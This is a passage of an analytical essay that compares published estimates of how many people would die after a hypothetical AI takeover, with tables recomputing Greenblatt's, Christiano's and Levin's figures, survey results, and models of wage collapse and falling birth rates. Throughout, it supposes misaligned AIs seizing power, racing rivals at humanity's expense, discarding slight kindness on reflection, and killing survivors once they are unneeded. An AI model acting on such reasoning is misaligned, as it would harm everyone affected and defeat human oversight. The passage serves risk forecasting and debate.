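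His critics suspect that this is a human quirk, because people are bad at responding to scale. One commenter thought the same weakness would cripple an advanced mind in so many ways that a superintelligence was unlikely to have it. Another calculated how much computing would be given up to keep people alive, assuming that matter can perform 10³⁵ operations per second per kilogram. If each person needs eight tonnes of matter to live in modest comfort, that matter could do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers could do in about three billion years.

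Greenblatt asked whether humans would destroy aliens for the sake of that much computing. The commenter wasn't reassured, and described a planet whose people believe that the best possible future is for everyone, including children, to become paperclips. Many humans would want to intervene by force, however strongly the inhabitants objected. This is a fair point about how conditional human respect is, but the humans in the example would be trying to save the children, so it is weak evidence of whether they would kill a harmless species for its raw materials.

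An AI's slight concern for people would also have to last through a long plan. Suppose that at each of three stages, the AI independently has a one in a hundred chance of choosing to keep Earth over something it likes better. Earth then has a one in a million chance of surviving. An AI with a firm rule about what share of its resources to set aside for people wouldn't have this problem, because it wouldn't reconsider at each stage.

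Humans show that an intelligent species can have share-of-wealth preferences, but not that AI training would produce them. Nobody has yet observed how any mind behaves when a small kindness requires giving up billions of stars.

### How an AI that cares could still let people die

Even the right kind of concern might not keep people alive if an AI cares about too many other things. Raemon, who had pressed Greenblatt on uploads, also suggested that an AI might care as much about countless other things as about people. If it sets aside a billionth of its wealth for minor causes and splits that equally among a thousand of them, including humanity, then humanity gets a trillionth. That might be enough for uploads but not for shelters. Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar argument. If Arnault spent $77 on each of many things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about two billion of them,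 and there are far more possible things than that.

An AI whose kindness extended to every weaker creature would have to give up more than one that cared only about people. Shelters could keep people alive, but preserving the habitats of whales and rainforest frogs would mean sparing Earth, and a three-year delay would mean giving up 36 times as much as a one-month delay. An AI willing to give up an amount in between might save people and let the wild animals die, or it might scan every species and keep none of them alive.

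An impatient AI could lose far more from a delay. Ord's figures assume that the AI values a galaxy equally no matter when it gets there. If it instead discounted the future by 5 percent a year, an ordinary rate for a human investor, a month's delay would lose it about 0.4 percent of all the value it could gain, some 250 million times the loss shown in the table. Greenblatt accepts that impatience could outweigh a small motive to keep people alive, but he thinks very impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of what they want would have lost its value by the time they won, and they would be more willing to accept a deal from people beforehand.

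A patient AI might be unable to wait if it had rivals. Christiano considered this the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A delay of a few days barely changes the total that the AIs will get, but it can greatly change how much each one gets. Suppose two AIs are equally strong and each doubles its industry every month. If one stops for a month to shelter people, its rival becomes twice as strong. If they later divide the universe in proportion to their strength, the share of the AI that stopped falls from a half to a third. The two could avoid this by agreeing to stop together, so the danger arises when they can't trust each other or can't check what the other is doing. Soares expects this to be less of a problem because he thinks a single AI could win quickly enough to cut the contest short.

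The AI might also never get round to keeping people alive. Greenblatt observed that people and organisations hardly ever do a good job on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work, because each one takes attention and planning. Keeping humanity alive would be a fiddly task, and the AI would have to do it during the busiest months of an industrial boom. Greenblatt thinks this failure is plausible but unlikely, since an AI running an expansion on that scale might be better than people at handling small jobs.

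### Whether training would make an AI kind

In a second exchange with Soares in 2023, Christiano explained why he expects AIs to have some concern for people. He defined kindness as giving weaker existing beings a little of what they want when doing so takes almost no resources, and he thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on that. He argued that because humans are the only example of such an intelligent mind, anyone confident that AI will spend less than a trillionth must be confident that it will be a million times less kind than humans. He also argued that kindness on that scale uses so few resources that evolution and training would put little pressure on minds to lose it.

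Soares thinks niceness, like honour, came from a history that AI doesn't share. Niceness helped people's ancestors form alliances and raise more children, but other traits could have had the same effects, such as a reputation for honesty or a mind that others can easily read. Human empathy may also depend on how the brain works. A person probably imagines someone else's pain with the same parts of the brain that register their own, so imagining it hurts. An AI might model people with mechanisms quite unlike those it uses for itself, and predict their pain accurately without being bothered by it.

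Even if training did instil some niceness, Soares doubts it would survive once the AI examined its own motives. Suppose the AI notices that it acts kindly only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. A human who noticed this might decide to be kinder to strangers, but the AI could just as well remove the inconsistency by dropping the kindness.

Yudkowsky has offered a longer list of accidents that made humans kind, including the need to trade favours and the habit of understanding others through empathy. Christiano, unlike Yudkowsky, thought the longer list made kindness in other minds more likely. If ten unrelated influences each made humans a bit kinder, other minds probably have ten influences of their own, and the totals should differ less than if one freak event had made humans kind. For AI, he would include learning by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and being rewarded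 by its trainers for being helpful and considerate. But he found one of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling. Humans stopped evolving under strong pressure before they became clever, whereas AI training continues as the AI gets smarter, so kindness would eventually disappear if training kept punishing it.

They disagreed even more about what a slightly kind AI would do. Soares said he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could turn them into creatures who understood friendship. An AI might make the same choice about humanity and spend a billionth of its resources on an improved version. It would also have to decide which wishes to grant. A baby can't say whether it wants to grow up, and many adults given unlimited wishes would soon ruin themselves.

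Christiano thought most people would treat a weaker species better than this. They would ask the fish, find that the fish hated the idea, and try something else. Ordinary respect for someone's choices is usually enough to help them without doing what they regard as murder, even if the helper lacks a perfect theory of their deepest values.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that any such respect would last. He compared it to caring about what the gods wanted, which many people stopped doing without becoming crueller, because they no longer thought that gods were real. He thought a superintelligence might come to see "the preferences of existing weak agents" as a similar confusion. Christiano didn't believe that people would give up 99 percent of their kindness to existing beings if they had longer to think, and he suspected that most of the public would agree.

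Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat toward thinking that a random misaligned AI would keep people and warp them in some direction it liked instead of killing them, although for now he would commit only to a probability of "at least 1 in 1000". He also accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences in exactly the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. The remaining dispute was over how easily an AI could fail to do this in the right way.

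Greenblatt has become less confident of the AI's own kindness. In later comments on his *Notes*, he put the chance that AIs would care enough to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive at about 35 percent, leaving aside anything outsiders might offer in return. Raemon put the chance that niceness would save people at no more than about 25 percent, and would personally go much lower. A ten-billionth is two galaxies, enough for shelters but not for a three-year delay to spare Earth. So in many of the futures where Greenblatt expects kindness to work, people would survive but lose Earth.

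### Alive but powerless

Nesov expects people to survive comfortably but never get their power back, a result he calls permanent disempowerment. He reasons that if humans discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, most wouldn't want it to die out or suffer, as long as protecting it took very few resources and carried no risk. AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and their developers make at least some effort to give them decent values. Nesov thinks this could plausibly leave them with about the same regard for humanity, even if efforts to align them mostly failed.

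An AI with this attitude would leave room for people because they are already there, even if it didn't think humans were the best possible use of their atoms. Other writers call this respecting boundaries. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbitrary coordination norms* builds on a suggestion by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that such norms should arise, to some extent, in many kinds of society. It uses game theory to argue that it makes sense for boundaries to last, with people's wish to keep their sense of free will as an example. The argument works best for parties who can hurt or help each other. After a takeover people could do neither, so an AI would have to respect the boundaries of those who can't enforce them, as humans would with the octopuses.

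A commenter objected that people have driven many species extinct and treated many weaker peoples terribly, so learning from them might not make an AI gentle. Nesov answers that such cruelty usually has a use. Species die out when they are expensive to protect, and farm animals suffer because people value cheap meat. He argues that a mature superintelligence would gain nothing from human labour or human bodies, so it would have no reason to keep people in bad conditions. If it decided to keep them, it could give them excellent lives using very few of its resources. But Nesov admits that this wouldn't make the AI want to keep them, and that his argument fails if it lacks some minimal regard for people.

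People would still lose nearly everything else. Nesov describes a humanity that lives well on a tiny fraction of the universe's resources but can't grow into anything like the minds that run the rest. It would also run out of resources sooner, because long after the last stars have burned out, how long a civilisation lasts will depend on how much it has stored. One reader called this balance fragile, because AIs that valued people slightly less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share some real power. Nesov roughly guesses that there is a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 2 percent chance that people get a large share of the universe, which leaves permanent disempowerment as by far the most likely outcome.

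The transition would be the dangerous time. Nesov thinks the first AIs to match humans might hold back superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until they knew how to build it safely. That would make their regard for people more likely to pass to whatever came next. But an AI in a hurry to start industry on Earth might prefer to digitise everyone and rebuild their bodies when it was more convenient. An AI willing to use even fewer resources on people might keep only human genetic data and the contents of the internet, and use them to start humanity again later. As Nesov acknowledges, this would preserve a future for humanity while killing everyone now alive.

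## Estimates of how many would die

Very few people have put numbers on how many would die after an AI takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die but don't give a percentage. Christiano, Greenblatt and Levin give percentages, and Greenblatt has changed his more than once. Christiano's first estimate and Greenblatt's earliest ones come from comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. The figures below assume a takeover, except those in the last row.

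| Who and when | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Billions of people die | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | The AI kills more than 99% of people; the AI kills everyone | 50%; 33% |
| Greenblatt, later edit to the 2023 comment | The AI kills more than half of people; more than 99% | 40%; 20% |
| Greenblatt, September 2025 | Expected fatalities; extinction within 300 years | About 50%; about 25% |
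| Greenblatt, later comment | More than half of people die from industrial expansion; something effectively like extinction | 35%; 25% |
| Levin, 2026 | Expected fatalities | About 89% |
| Levin, 2026, not conditional on takeover | Extinction or a tiny remnant; between 1% and 99% die; fewer than 1% die | 29%; 8%; 63% |

The same chance of passing a threshold can be compatible with very different death tolls. If "billions" means two billion people, about a quarter of humanity, Christiano's 50 percent chance is compatible with expected fatalities of about 12 to 62 percent. Greenblatt's edited figures allow 30 to 70 percent.

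Christiano was more precise elsewhere in 2023, giving a 22 percent chance of a takeover and an 11 percent chance of one that kills more than half of humanity within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete. So he expects about half of takeovers to kill most people. He added that his probability of most people dying was fairly close to the share of people he expected to die. His estimate is one of the few that set a deadline for the deaths.

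### How Greenblatt reaches 50 percent

The calculation in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* starts with industrial expansion. Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares slightly or because somebody else would reward it. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because the AI is impatient or is racing against rivals. The chance that the AI has a motive and that it is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 percent, which he rounds to 70.

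He also gives a 30 percent chance that the motive is large, meaning the AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on keeping people alive. A motive that strong would probably overcome the obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20 percent to about 15. People are then safe from the expansion in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72 percent of takeovers and unsafe in 28 percent. Some AIs might not want rapid growth, so he reduces the 28 percent to a 25 percent chance that a high fraction of people die. That 25 percent includes a 15 percent chance of extinction.

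To turn these chances into expected deaths, he adds three amounts:

- 15 points come from extinction.
- About 7 come from the 10 percent of takeovers in which the expansion kills a high fraction of people but not everyone, which implies that some 70 percent die in those cases.
- Another 7 or so come from the remaining takeovers, in which the expansion kills fewer people.

The total is 29 percent, or about 30.

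Greenblatt thinks hostility adds less risk. He gives an 8 percent chance that a hostile AI causes many deaths, including a 4 percent chance that it causes extinction. He expects more deaths from the takeover itself, which he thinks could kill almost nobody or a majority of people. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he guesses that the takeover kills 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction.

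Greenblatt doesn't explain how he combined these numbers, but treating the three causes as independent gives results very close to his totals. The chance that humanity survives all three is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 78 percent, so extinction is about 22 percent likely, which he rounds up to 25.

The same method can estimate one person's chance of survival. On average, the expansion kills 29 percent of people and the takeover kills 25 percent. Hostility kills about 7 percent, assuming it kills 70 percent of people when it causes many deaths without extinction. A random person therefore has about a 50 percent chance of surviving all three (0.71 × 0.75 × 0.93). Greenblatt instead adds the 25 percent chance of extinction to the deaths in the other 75 percent of takeovers, in which about 35 percent of people die, and gets a 51 percent chance of death.

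The causes probably aren't independent. An AI with a strong motive to keep people alive would try to avoid killing them both during the takeover and afterwards, so deaths from the different causes would be concentrated in the same futures. If the causes overlapped completely, the same inputs would give expected fatalities of only about 36 percent.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one of Greenblatt's inputs at a time shows how each affects the 50 percent estimate. In the results below, the other inputs stay the same and the causes are treated as independent.

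| Change | Expected fatalities | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 22% |
| A small motive is 35% likely, not 85% | 71% | 43% |
| A small motive is 15% likely | 80% | 52% |
| The takeover itself kills nobody | 34% | 18% |
| The takeover itself kills half of people on average, with the same chance of extinction | 67% | 22% |
| Hostility is twice as likely to cause deaths | 54% | 26% |

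The first change uses the 35 percent that Greenblatt later gave for the AI's own concern, so it roughly shows the outcome if nobody offers the AI anything for sparing people. The 15 percent comes from a reader who put the chance of an AI caring even "a little bit", for any reason, at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Both rows probably understate extinction, because they keep Greenblatt's assumption that 60 percent of mass deaths from expansion end in extinction, while he also thinks that everyone would die if the AI had no motive to spare them.

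Doubling the risk from hostility barely changes the total. The total depends much more on how many people are killed in the takeover itself, which Greenblatt is especially unsure about. Someone who accepted all his claims about an AI's motives could still expect anywhere from a third to two thirds of humanity to die.

In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 percent, and put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at perhaps 25 percent. Much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction. He didn't publish a new total, but if the 25 percent refers to expansion alone and his other inputs stay the same, expected fatalities rise to about 57 percent of humanity and the chance of extinction to about 32 percent.

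### Nearly everyone or hardly anyone

Levin thinks Greenblatt puts too much weight on outcomes in the middle, and that a powerful AI would probably either kill relatively few people or drive humanity to extinction.

One reason is that people would fight back. Industry could kill billions of people without meeting resistance only if the AI disempowered everyone almost instantly. The AI would also, oddly, have to care enough about people to choose a way of taking power that didn't kill them, even if it was harder, but too little to mind killing billions by accident afterwards. Levin thinks it more likely that people who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately, and would either beat the AI before it had a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them.

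Defences also tend to hold until they suddenly fail. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories prevent many deaths, but if the hospitals fill up and the factories close, deaths can jump more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy for years, but massacres can soon follow if the army is defeated. Levin expects the same pattern in a war against a superintelligence, because people depend on armies, hospitals, power grids and supply chains that could all fail together.

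Levin's other argument is that few combinations of ability and intention would lead an AI to kill about half of humanity. Airliner accidents follow a similar pattern. Of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35 or 50 percent, because few combinations of speed and angle produce an impact that about half the passengers can survive. Electronics can also survive in many climates that people can't, so an AI that remade the planet for machines could easily push conditions far beyond what any human could live through. Levin adds that an irrational AI might kill people even when doing so harmed its own interests.

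A respondent to an online poll about AI doom similarly argued that people who are powerless, worthless and in the way "just end up dead". The poll's organiser replied with Christiano's argument that a very small amount of kindness would be enough to keep them alive.

The air-crash comparison is weaker than the argument about defences. Everyone on an airliner goes through the same impact, whereas people live on every continent and most disasters would hit some places harder than others. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of people, which is well inside the middle range that Levin considers narrow. Levin's argument about resistance is also weaker if people hand over power gradually. By the time they saw the oceans warming, they might have no army left to fight with, and the AI would have no need to exterminate them.

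Levin's 89 percent also depends on what counts as a takeover. The 29, 8 and 63 percent cover all futures, including those in which AI never takes over. They give 89 percent if takeovers are exactly the first two groups, which add up to 37 percent, and if half of humanity dies on average in the middle group:

(29 × 100% + 8 × 50%) ÷ 37 = 89%

The 89 percent figure leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which would fall in the 63 percent group. If they made up 10 of those 63 points, expected fatalities would drop to 33 ÷ 47 = 70 percent. If half of all takeovers killed hardly anyone, the figure would be 45 percent, lower than Greenblatt's 50 percent. Greenblatt's definition includes bloodless takeovers, so some of the gap between 50 and 89 percent may exist because the two estimates cover different sets of futures.

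Levin describes the 89 percent as arithmetically closer to Yudkowsky and Soares but geometrically closer to Greenblatt. It is 11 percentage points below certain death for everyone and 39 above Greenblatt's 50 percent. The geometric comparison uses the ratio of survivors. Levin expects 11 percent of people to survive, which is about a fifth as many as Greenblatt expects, but 110 times as many as someone would expect who thought one person in a thousand would survive.

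### A long middle or a cliff

Neither Greenblatt nor Levin has published a curve of deaths over time, but their arguments suggest very different shapes. Suppose that killing for power and out of hostility takes place over the first year, and that deaths from industrial expansion are spread evenly over the next five. Greenblatt has said only that he pictured most deaths within a few years, so the exact dates here are illustrative. For Levin, suppose that people's defences have just failed when the takeover happens and that the killing takes less than a month. Averaged over all the takeovers each of them imagines, the share of people killed would be:

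| Time since takeover | Greenblatt's September 2025 inputs | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 3% | 89% |
| One year | 30% | 89% |
| Three years | 38% | 89% |
| Six years | 50% | 89% |
| Twenty years | 50% | 89% |

Greenblatt's curve includes a long period when many people are dead and many are still alive. A person would have a 70 percent chance of being alive after one year and a 50 percent chance of being alive after six. On Levin's curve, almost all the danger comes in the first month, and anyone who survived it would have a good chance of staying alive.

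Each average combines different outcomes, so no single future would follow it. In Levin's estimates, 29 of every 37 takeovers end with everyone dead or only a tiny remnant alive, and the other 8 end somewhere in between. Greenblatt's average includes both sudden extinctions and takeovers that kill nobody.

The sudden rise in deaths could also come before the takeover. If people fought for months and their defences collapsed on the last day of the war, most of them might die just before the AI had effectively all power. A low death toll early in such a war would give little reason to expect a low final toll, because Levin expects deaths to stay low until the defences fail.

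### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some readers doubt that anyone should put percentages on this. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes never knew how seriously to take the numbers, and wondered whether people should at some point admit they don't know enough to give any. Axios makes the same objection to estimates of the chance that AI will kill off humanity, saying nobody can determine that chance scientifically.

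The forecasters' revisions and caveats support these doubts. Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance that an AI kills more than 99 percent of people from 50 percent to 20 percent, although no takeover had occurred to provide evidence. Christiano said he might answer a question like this with 50 percent one day, 66 percent the next and 33 percent the day after, and told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. One person who responded with their own estimates assigned a third of the probability to futures outside all of their categories. Greenblatt called his notes "pretty low-effort" and was sorry that LessWrong had featured them instead of something better.

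In reply to the commenter's objection, another reader concluded that believing the numbers wouldn't change the best strategy. That conclusion doesn't help a person who wants to know whether their family would survive.

Christiano's reason for using numbers, to communicate what he believes, is more persuasive. He doesn't claim that a calibrated model produced them. If Greenblatt had written only that an AI would probably have some reason to spare people, a critic who put the chance at 15 percent would have struggled to show how much they disagreed. Because Greenblatt gave numbers, readers can work out that this one disagreement moves expected fatalities from 50 percent to about 80 percent. The percentages are weak forecasts, but they help people identify which assumptions they need to argue about.

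### What surveys have asked

No survey of experts or forecasters from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked how many people would die if AI took over. Such a survey would at least show whether these few estimates are unusual.

The closest thing to a survey on this question is *Quick polls on AGI doom*, which the Effective Altruism Forum hosted in December 2025. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board. The median estimate was a 15 percent chance that AGI would lead to mass loss of life, and also 15 percent that it would lead to people losing power without mass loss of life. If every mass death came from a takeover, about half of takeovers would be deadly, in line with Christiano. But only 12 people answered the first question and no more than seven answered the second. The organiser noted that a much larger survey of AI experts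 had not separated extinction from loss of power. Of the 21 people who answered a question on the meaning of "doom", about 80 percent didn't think loss of power alone was enough to qualify.

Larger surveys ask about deaths from AI in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what a panel of experts thought in May and June about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

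| Catastrophe happens by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The experts disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill 10 percent of people, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

To estimate deaths after a takeover from these answers, one would also need to know how likely the same experts think a takeover is. Suppose they thought the whole 10 percent risk came from takeovers. If they thought a takeover was 20 percent likely by 2100, then half of takeovers would kill more than a tenth of humanity. If they thought it was 10 percent likely, then all takeovers would.

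*Prioritizing risks from AI* is even harder to use for estimating deaths because it also counts catastrophes that kill no one. It asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and they judged that 18 had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less tangible harm on a civilisational scale.

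The blogger Scott Alexander gives numbers that come closer to answering the question in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. He defines a point of no return after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and gives a 20 percent chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to do so. If they don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30 percent chance that something else permanently limits its potential, which is 24 percent of all futures. That 24 percent includes human dictatorships and wars as well as partly misaligned AIs. If all of it were AI takeover, AIs would want to eliminate humanity in 45 percent of takeovers (20 ÷ 44). If only some of it were, the share would be higher. Assuming that AIs past the point of no return succeed, even 45 percent is well above Greenblatt's 25 percent for extinction.

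*Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by at least 95 percent. The forecast from 309 participants is 30 percent. Levin's numbers imply a figure closer to 78 percent, because 29 of the 37 percentage points for outcomes that kill more than 1 percent of people are for extinction or the survival of a tiny remnant. The Metaculus forecasters therefore seem to expect a much larger share of disasters to be partial than Levin does, although their question also covers catastrophes without a takeover, which might be less deadly. They also have little incentive to predict near-extinction, because they would probably not survive to receive points for a correct forecast.

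## The view that humanity dwindles over generations

Most of the deaths in these estimates come from AI systems fighting people or from AI-run industry overrunning the planet. Some researchers instead expect people to lose control without a fight, as businesses, voters and governments hand one task after another to machines that do it better. They expect humanity to dwindle afterwards because the economy has no use for people and no institution has a reason to support them. This could in principle take centuries, although several people who hold this view expect it to happen much faster.

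### Why institutions would stop serving people

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues described the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and enough public consent to stay in office. A government that let its people starve would lose revenue and might lose its army. If AI could do all the work and the fighting, that pressure to look after people would disappear. This could happen without any AI plotting against people, because a company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't.

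The same could happen to culture. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes much of the argument but agrees with this part. In the past, a community whose beliefs stopped its members from working would fail. Once machines do the work, a society could adopt beliefs that are deadly for people and still stay rich.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the result to rentier states, countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman that live on oil income instead of their citizens' labour. A government that lived on taxes from AI would likewise have less reason to listen to its citizens. But the comparison gives little support to a prediction of mass death, because foreigners do most of the private-sector work in Saudi Arabia and Saudis still live about as long as Americans. However, Saudi rulers share a country with their citizens and have to fear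 revolt, and an AI might have neither reason to keep people content.

People could also lose all influence and still live well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and any realistic way of regaining it, and says people might remain numerous and prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues offer a grimmer comparison, to "cattle in an industrial farm".

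A gradual handover is an AI takeover in Greenblatt's sense only if the AIs are misaligned and end up with effectively all the power. Even then, year zero is hard to date, because there may be no particular day on which people lose the ability to retake control.

### Comparative advantage and the price of food

Many economists would answer that people can always find something to sell. In Yudkowsky's example of hot dogs and buns, from *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, two countries gain from trade even though one is better at making both. Noah Smith applies the same theorem, comparative advantage, to jobs in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he wrote in 2024 and republished in 2026 on his economics blog, Noahpinion.

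In Smith's example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can do either $1,000 worth of good in a one-hour medical appointment or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor can do $200 worth of good in the appointment. Suppose the doctor could do only $20 worth of engineering in the same hour.

| Who does what | Medicine | Engineering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sees the patient, human does the engineering | $1,000 | $20 | $1,020 |
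| Human sees the patient, AI does the engineering | $200 | $2,000 | $2,200 |

The AI is five times better than the doctor at medicine and a hundred times better at engineering. For each dollar's worth of medicine it produces, the AI gives up two dollars' worth of engineering, while the doctor gives up only ten cents' worth. The doctor therefore has a comparative advantage in medicine, and it still makes sense to employ the doctor. Smith argues that cheaper computing doesn't remove this advantage, because a richer society will find more valuable uses for the AI's time.

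The theorem guarantees that both sides gain from the trade, but it puts no lower limit on what the doctor earns. Suppose a worker's best contribution is worth $40 a day, and the food, water and housing they need cost $15. Operators of solar farms and data centres then bid for the same land and energy, which they can use to make $60 a day. The cost of the worker's necessities rises towards $60, at which point the worker is $20 short. Taking the job is still better for the worker than earning nothing, and the employer still profits from it, so comparative advantage holds until the worker starves. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* makes the general point that no "iron law of economics" ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

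Smith accepts this. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, and it didn't save them when cars became a better use of city land and of people's time. People and AI both need energy, so AI could become valuable enough to price people out of fuel and food. Smith thinks the danger is limited because chips are hard to make for reasons other than energy, such as the cost of a chip factory, which doubles about every four years. He also expects governments to cap AI's use of land and energy, or tax its owners, before people starve. After a takeover, no human government could do either, and Smith assumes throughout that humans own the AI.

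### How far wages could fall

Matthew Barnett (2025) works out the effect on pay in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. AGI here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are each between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ. Because a is less than 1, adding workers, as AGI does, lowers the wage.

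With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, a wage of $50 a day falls to about $8 if AGI multiplies the workforce by 100 and nothing else changes. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage stays at $50. So a sudden crash in wages requires AI workers to multiply much faster than the factories and roads they use. Barnett thinks that is plausible, since the world's computing power doubles every few years and doubling America's railways would be a huge job.

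Over a longer period, land matters more, because investment can't create it. Suppose land has a weight of 0.1 in the formula, leaving labour at 0.6 and capital at 0.3. A hundredfold increase in both workers and capital now lowers the wage to about $32, and a millionfold increase lowers it to about $13. Technology can offset this fall in wages for as long as it keeps improving. Barnett argues that it can't improve forever, because even 1 percent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

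In an economy of humans, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die, labour becomes scarce and wages recover. AGI removes this floor, because machines can replace the dead workers for the price of the energy they run on. Barnett guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Barnett doesn't assume a takeover or predict starvation, and expects that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

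### How quickly neglect would kill

If those other sources of income failed, people with nothing to sell except their work would die first. People with savings or farmland could hold out longer. Famine kills within months once people can't get food, so the deaths would probably come in waves as food became too expensive in one region after another. Smith mentions a precedent from India in the late 1800s, when growing cash crops for distant buyers is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions.

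Neglect of hospitals and water systems would kill people more slowly. If it doubled today's death rate, about 7 percent of people would die early within ten years, and about a third within fifty. If large cities lost all clean water, people would die much sooner.

Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman describe the end of such a process in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They classify the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans according to whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. They illustrate each of the five categories with a story, and the stories differ in how fast control passes and how fast people die.

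| Who intends to kill | How control slips away | How people die |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Over several years, robots become most of the workers, consumers and voters | Most starve within a few years of the world giving up farming |
| States | Armies leave more and more decisions to drones | Automated reprisals grow into a world war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies become self-sufficient and fight governments | Most die within months of a biological attack |
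| Individuals | No handover is necessary | A small group carries out a coordinated attack |
| AI | Two AI systems suddenly seize the internet and many robots | A war kills a large part of humanity, and the AIs kill the survivors once they don't need them |

Only the unintentional path leads to death through economic replacement. In that scenario, humanoid robots become common from 2027 and join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than farming it, and pollution that doesn't harm machines gets worse. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes, and machines kill those who turn to violence. The killing is slower than in a war but still far too fast for falling births to matter.

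The AI path also includes a slow period, in which the survivors of the war live pleasantly under AI rule while the AIs build an economy that can run without people. The death toll would rise steeply, stay level for an unknown number of years and then jump to 100 percent of the population.

Critch had already put dates on the economic path in *My motivation and theory of change*, a 2024 post about working in healthcare AI. He gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would go extinct by gradually ceding the Earth to AI, with the last people most likely dying between 2040 and 2050. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, likewise thinks people are unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment for long.

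### Too few births

Critch and Tsimerman left out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because they thought killing was more abrupt and therefore more urgent to prevent. They apologised in case the omission was a moral failing. Yet humanity would dwindle over generations only through falling births.

With 2.1 births per woman as the replacement rate, a population of 8 billion becomes, after n generations:

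8 billion × (births per woman ÷ 2.1)ⁿ

If a generation lasts 30 years, one child per woman leaves about 5 million people after 300 years. The result depends heavily on the birth rate:

| Births per woman | People after 90 years | People after 300 years | Years until fewer than 1,000 are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5 billion | 1.7 billion | 3,100 |
| 1.5 | 2.9 billion | 280 million | 1,400 |
| 1.0 | 860 million | 5 million | 640 |
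| 0.7 | 300 million | 140,000 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 110 million | 5,000 | 330 |
| 0.2 | 7 million | None | 200 |

South Korea's birth rate fell to about 0.7 children per woman in 2023, so the fourth row describes a world in which every country has that rate for three centuries. For low births alone to end humanity within Greenblatt's 300-year limit, the rate would have to be about 0.2, or one child for every five women. A population might become too small to sustain itself before low births alone brought it to zero.

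The model is crude. Several generations are alive at the same time, so the real population would start to fall later than the table suggests. The model also assumes that people keep dying of old age. If the AI cured ageing, the population would grow even with one child per woman.

A bigger weakness is the assumption that everyone has the same number of children. Suppose that 99 percent of people average one child per woman, while the other 1 percent average three and raise their children to do the same. After ten generations, the 99 percent have shrunk to about 5 million, and the 1 percent have grown from 80 million to 2.8 billion. Unless something stops such groups from growing or changes their habits, humanity doesn't dwindle. An AI-run economy might stop their growth by making children unaffordable, but parents who can't afford to feed children may soon be unable to feed themselves, and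 hunger would then kill people long before humanity died out from low birth rates.

### Whether people would stand by

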